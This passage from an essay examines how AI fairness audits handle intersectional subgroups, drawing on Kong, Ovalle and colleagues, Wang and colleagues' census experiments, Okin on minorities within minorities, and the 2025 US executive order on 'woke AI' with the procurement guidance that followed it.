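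Equal rates can also preserve inequality. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate program in philosophy, and an algorithm admits a third of each group, which is 10 white men and 1 Black woman. According to a 2016 estimate, only about 40 Black women had ever earned a philosophy doctorate in the United States, so Kong thinks a fair algorithm might admit two or all three of the Black women.

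In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) examined how AI fairness researchers use intersectionality. They checked 30 papers for six themes that the sociologists Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge consider central to it. Each theme had three or four questions, such as whether the authors mention power, and they counted a paper as engaging with the theme if it answered at least one.

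| Theme | Papers that engaged with it |
|---|---|
| Complexity, which papers often reduced to having many subgroups | 97% |
| Social inequality | 83% |
| Social justice | 83% |
| Relationality, or how social structures and categories shape one another | 60% |
| Social context | 57% |
| Social power | 53% |

This was a low bar, and when Ovalle and colleagues counted only papers that answered at least three questions, the share addressing relationality fell from 60 to 7 percent. Papers that discussed power mostly located it in the AI system, and seldom in the people who decide what the system is for. Ovalle and colleagues call *Gender Shades* a study of intersecting subgroups rather than a work on intersectionality.

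The percentages are rough because the sample came from a single search phrase and as few as one person judged the themes in 19 of the papers. They are still consistent with the metrics described earlier, most of which require only attributes and outcomes.

The best reply is that the critics need subgroup figures too. Kong's case about philosophy departments depends on a count of Black women with doctorates. Premise 3 is true of any count, including the number of Black women on General Motors' production lines. That number could not explain the seniority rule, but without it the plaintiffs would have struggled to show how the rule affected them.

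Better measurement can also meet part of the objection. Many metrics measure only the size of the largest gap between groups. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) point out in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* that such a metric would not change if someone swapped the labels for Black women and white men. They trained classifiers to predict high income from Californian census data, and compared how well each one recognized high earners in four groups defined by race and sex. The method of Kearns and colleagues cut the largest gap from 13.9 to 6.7 percentage points. But in every run, the group with the smallest share of high earners still came last and the group with the largest share came first. An auditor can reveal this by reporting the groups' ranks along with the gap.

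Kong calls equalizing results across subgroups "a step forward", and Ovalle and colleagues write that they "do not reject subgroup fairness outright". Their objection is a reason not to stop at measurement, and it is strongest when the task itself is in doubt. A tool that predicts reoffending could be equally accurate for every subgroup and still help keep poor people in prison longer. A good audit result might then make the tool harder to oppose. Kong would start by asking whether the aim should be rehabilitation instead.

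A similar question for language models is who chose the raters and who wrote the principles. A model's representativeness score for Muslim women gives no information about either.

### Where the list of attributes ends

Kong turns the *DeGraffenreid* judge's worry about endless new classes into a dilemma for auditors, who can either include every attribute that might matter or stop somewhere.

An audit that includes every attribute has too few people to fill its subgroups. Thirty binary attributes produce more than a billion subgroups, most of them empty or with a single member. The audit is then comparing individuals, and it no longer does anything in particular for women of color.

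If they stop earlier, they leave somebody out, which Kong considers fairness gerrymandering again. Kearns et al. and Hébert-Johnson et al. stop at groups that are large enough to measure and that a computer can identify. Kong replies that a group may be rare in the data because of oppression.

In one of Kong's examples, a company often promoted Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees, but seldom promoted Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees. Hiring software trained on the company's records will favor applicants like the first group. We can't tell from the records alone whether the second group needs protection or was just unlucky.

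Sometimes the data lacks the category an auditor needs. Kong cites the experience of Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary scholar, with airport body scanners. The operator has to press a button for male or female, and the scanner flags Costanza-Chock's body as a risk either way. An auditor could not use the scanner's records to calculate a false alarm rate for nonbinary passengers, because the records would list them all as men or women. Somebody has to recognize the category before anyone can measure it, and Kong rightly calls this a political problem.

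In ordinary cases, the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a stopping point can be open to challenge without being arbitrary. Himmelreich and colleagues mention that Hungarian Roma face discrimination in housing and French people of North African descent face it in the labor market. An auditor of rental software in Hungary therefore has good reason to start with Roma tenants, but no comparable reason to start with people who studied on one coast. Anyone who thinks the auditor has missed a group can present evidence of how that group is treated.

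Experiments can also help with the choice. Wang and colleagues used the census data to study the category "Asian Pacific Islander", which activists created in the late 1960s to unite quite different peoples. They trained six algorithms with this category as one group, as two groups, and as more than ten, such as Hmong and Cambodian, and tested every version on the most detailed groups. Training on the most detailed labels often didn't give the smallest gaps. When the task was to predict who traveled more than 20 minutes to work, the method of Kearns and colleagues had the smallest gap of all, about 3 percentage points, when it used only two groups. The algorithms may overfit to small groups, or some of the groups may be similar enough to benefit from being combined.

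Results for the category "Other" were similarly mixed. The researchers tried treating the people who chose it as a separate race, reassigning each of them to the race of the most similar person in the data, and leaving them out of training. Keeping them separate usually gave the most accurate predictions about their employment, but reassigning them worked better for income with two of the algorithms.

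In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether a model needs data from Black women to make good predictions about them. They trained it on one group at a time, using the same amount of data for each, and tested it on Black women. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who doesn't, so guessing would score 50 percent.

| Outcome | Trained on Black women | On white women | On Black men | On white men |
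|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 75% | 77% | 75% | 76% |
| Public health insurance | 74% | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| Long commute | 67% | 63% | 64% | 59% |

For income, it made little difference which group's data was used. For insurance, a mixture of data from white women and Black men worked almost as well as data from Black women. For commutes, even the best mixture did worse, which suggests that Black women's data contained something the other two groups' data did not. The results are noisy, with margins of one or two points on each score, but they suggest that whether a group needs separate treatment depends on the question, so no single list of groups is right for every audit.

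Wang and colleagues recommend evaluating a system on the most detailed groups available, with error bars for small ones, and using experiments and knowledge of the context to choose the groups for training. This advice doesn't fully resolve Kong's dilemma. In the study of Asian and Pacific Islander groups, the researchers dropped every group with fewer than 300 people, so the results don't cover the groups most at risk of being left out.

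Given this dilemma, auditors shouldn't treat a successful audit as proof that a system serves everyone well, but they should still check the groups they can name and measure. In an audit of values, the question can suggest which groups to start with. For a question about women's role in a mosque, religion and sex are obvious choices, and age is probably next.

### Minorities within minorities

Crenshaw objected to treating "women" as a group with one experience. Giving Black women a single score seems to repeat the mistake on a smaller scale, since Black women differ in wealth, sexuality and religion. Kong (2022) discusses how "Black women" can become a smaller unified identity that can itself be broken up. Wang and colleagues accept that treating groups as monoliths will always limit quantitative studies.

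The objection applies to an average, or to a model that gives one answer when a user asks it to speak as a Muslim woman. It applies much less to a distribution, which shows how much the members of a subgroup disagree. Researchers learned from measuring subgroups how much their members can disagree about AI outputs.

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin raised a harder problem in her 1990s essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*. She was writing about states that give cultural minorities special rights to protect their way of life. Her argument is roughly this:

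1. To protect a group's way of life, officials have to find out what it is.
2. They usually learn this from people who speak for the group, and these are mostly its more powerful members, often older men.
3. Such people benefit from some customs at the expense of women and girls, and have a reason to present those customs as essential.
4. By protecting what the group seems to value, the state can therefore increase their power over its weaker members.

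Okin opens with the example of France in the 1980s, where the government quietly allowed immigrant men to bring more than one wife into the country. When reporters eventually asked the wives, many said they disliked polygamy and found it even harder to bear in crowded French apartments. Other political theorists have extended the argument to religious dissenters and gay people, and call all these groups internal minorities, or minorities within minorities.

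A developer could easily make the French government's mistake. A developer who learns about Muslim values from clerics or community organization officers will get the views of people with authority. Training on published text may unintentionally have the same effect, because people with authority probably write more of what is published about a group's values. Asking a Muslim women's organization would help, but its leaders may be richer and better educated than most of the women they speak for.

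An anonymous survey avoids much of this, since a teenage girl's answer counts as much as a cleric's. Okin's argument is therefore a reason to survey individual members and be wary of relying on spokespeople. A survey can still mislead if a woman's relatives can see her answers. Some of Okin's critics also replied that she was too ready to see women who defend their traditions as victims, and an auditor who discounts these women's answers is no longer measuring their values.

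The objection to treating a group as if it had one mind therefore applies to attributing a single value to a subgroup, but an auditor can measure the subgroup without doing that.

### Being counted and having a say

Researchers, rather than the people surveyed, usually choose the topics, the possible answers and the groups to compare, and a developer then decides whether to act on the results. A model could match Muslim women's answers to every question in OpinionQA even if no Muslim woman had any influence over the questions or the model. If intersectionality is partly about who holds power, even a perfect match would not change who holds it.

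Kong wants researchers to involve affected people much earlier. Researchers building a fairer tool for predicting reoffending would talk extensively with defendants, prisoners, social workers, judges and others, instead of testing it only in a laboratory before releasing it.

Ovalle and colleagues point to a project by Harini Suresh and colleagues as a good example. The researchers worked with activists in the Americas who search through large numbers of news reports to record killings of women and girls. Together they designed datasets and models to find the relevant reports. The activists helped decide which killings should count, and some of the models focused on women at particular intersections instead of the statistical majority. The evaluation included both the usual accuracy figures and the activists' judgment of whether the results were useful.

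An outside auditor could have measured the models' accuracy for each group of women but would first have needed a definition of the killings to look for. The activists had a say in that definition. Participation can therefore change what a figure means, which a larger sample can't do.

Participation has weaknesses that measurement can help with. A project can work closely with only a few people, and those with the time and connections to take part may not be typical. The activists were also speaking partly for women who had died. Okin's problem recurs whenever a few people speak for a group, and surveying the others is one way to find out whether they agree. Researchers can also invite people to meetings and then ignore what they say.

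The case for measuring subgroups still holds despite this objection, but the objection affects when developers should consult the people being measured. If a developer consults Muslim women only after the audit, the women cannot choose what it tests.

### The US order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on July 23, 2025. The official text, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), mentions intersectionality once, in the statement of purpose. The order lists it with concepts such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism, and treats their "incorporation" into AI as part of "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI).

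The binding part of the order doesn't mention intersectionality. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking covers accuracy, objectivity and acknowledging uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives DEI as its example of an ideological dogma. These rules apply only to federal purchases.

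The supporters' case, drawn largely from the order's own text, has four steps:

1. Americans increasingly rely on AI for information, so they need it to be accurate.
2. Developers who build a contested social theory into a model can make its answers less accurate.
3. This has already happened. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in the images it made. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races.
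4. The government therefore shouldn't buy models built this way.

The third step has real support. In February 2024 Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people after it produced historical pictures of the kind the order describes. The benchmarks for difference awareness penalize a related mistake, ignoring differences between groups where they matter. Supporters can also quote intersectionality's own scholars. If intersectionality is a project for resisting oppression, as both Kong and Ovalle and colleagues hold, it involves political judgments that many citizens reject.

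Critics doubt that the order is neutral. An official has to decide which judgments are ideological, and the only dogma the order names is associated with the political left. Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* asks whether the new policy invites discrimination. It contrasts the policy with President Biden's order on AI, which warned that irresponsible use had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities".

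In *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, written before the order, Watson-Daniels (2024) makes a more general argument. The paper draws on the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva, who uses the term color-blind racism for ways of justifying racial inequality that sound neutral about race. One is to insist on applying the same rule to everyone while ignoring who was excluded in the past. Watson-Daniels argues that researchers who avoid the subject of race find it harder to detect racism. A company that stops comparing results by race because it fears looking ideological could have the same problem.

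The two sides disagree less about measurement than about what should follow from it. Whether a classifier makes more mistakes on darker-skinned women is a question of fact. The principle of truth-seeking gives no reason to avoid that question, and the order doesn't forbid companies to test for such differences. A developer who retrains a model to favor the worst-served group also makes a value judgment, and the order doesn't make clear whether an official would call that judgment ideological. The developer could reduce that risk by disclosing the judgment, which the order allows as a way to comply.

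The government's later documents are milder. The White House budget office's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025), repeats the two principles but drops the reference to DEI and doesn't mention intersectionality. It gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and it expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Agencies may ask vendors for the results of the vendors' own bias tests, such as tests with paired prompts on political topics. In *Lawfare*, Hickok (2026) criticized the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

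The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, then wrote a standard contract clause. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to a draft, and its "unbiased AI principles" were among the disputed points (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version took effect on October 19, 2026. It mostly drops that phrase and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity. The government may still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend their use at any time.

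The clause could change again because a formal rulemaking will follow, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The order itself remains in force. In October the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials guidance on carrying out the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

GSA's clause gives contractors a reason to keep measuring. They must tell the government within seven days about any material change that materially increases bias in a model's outputs. If "bias" includes giving worse answers to some groups, a contractor who never tests by group could miss such a change.
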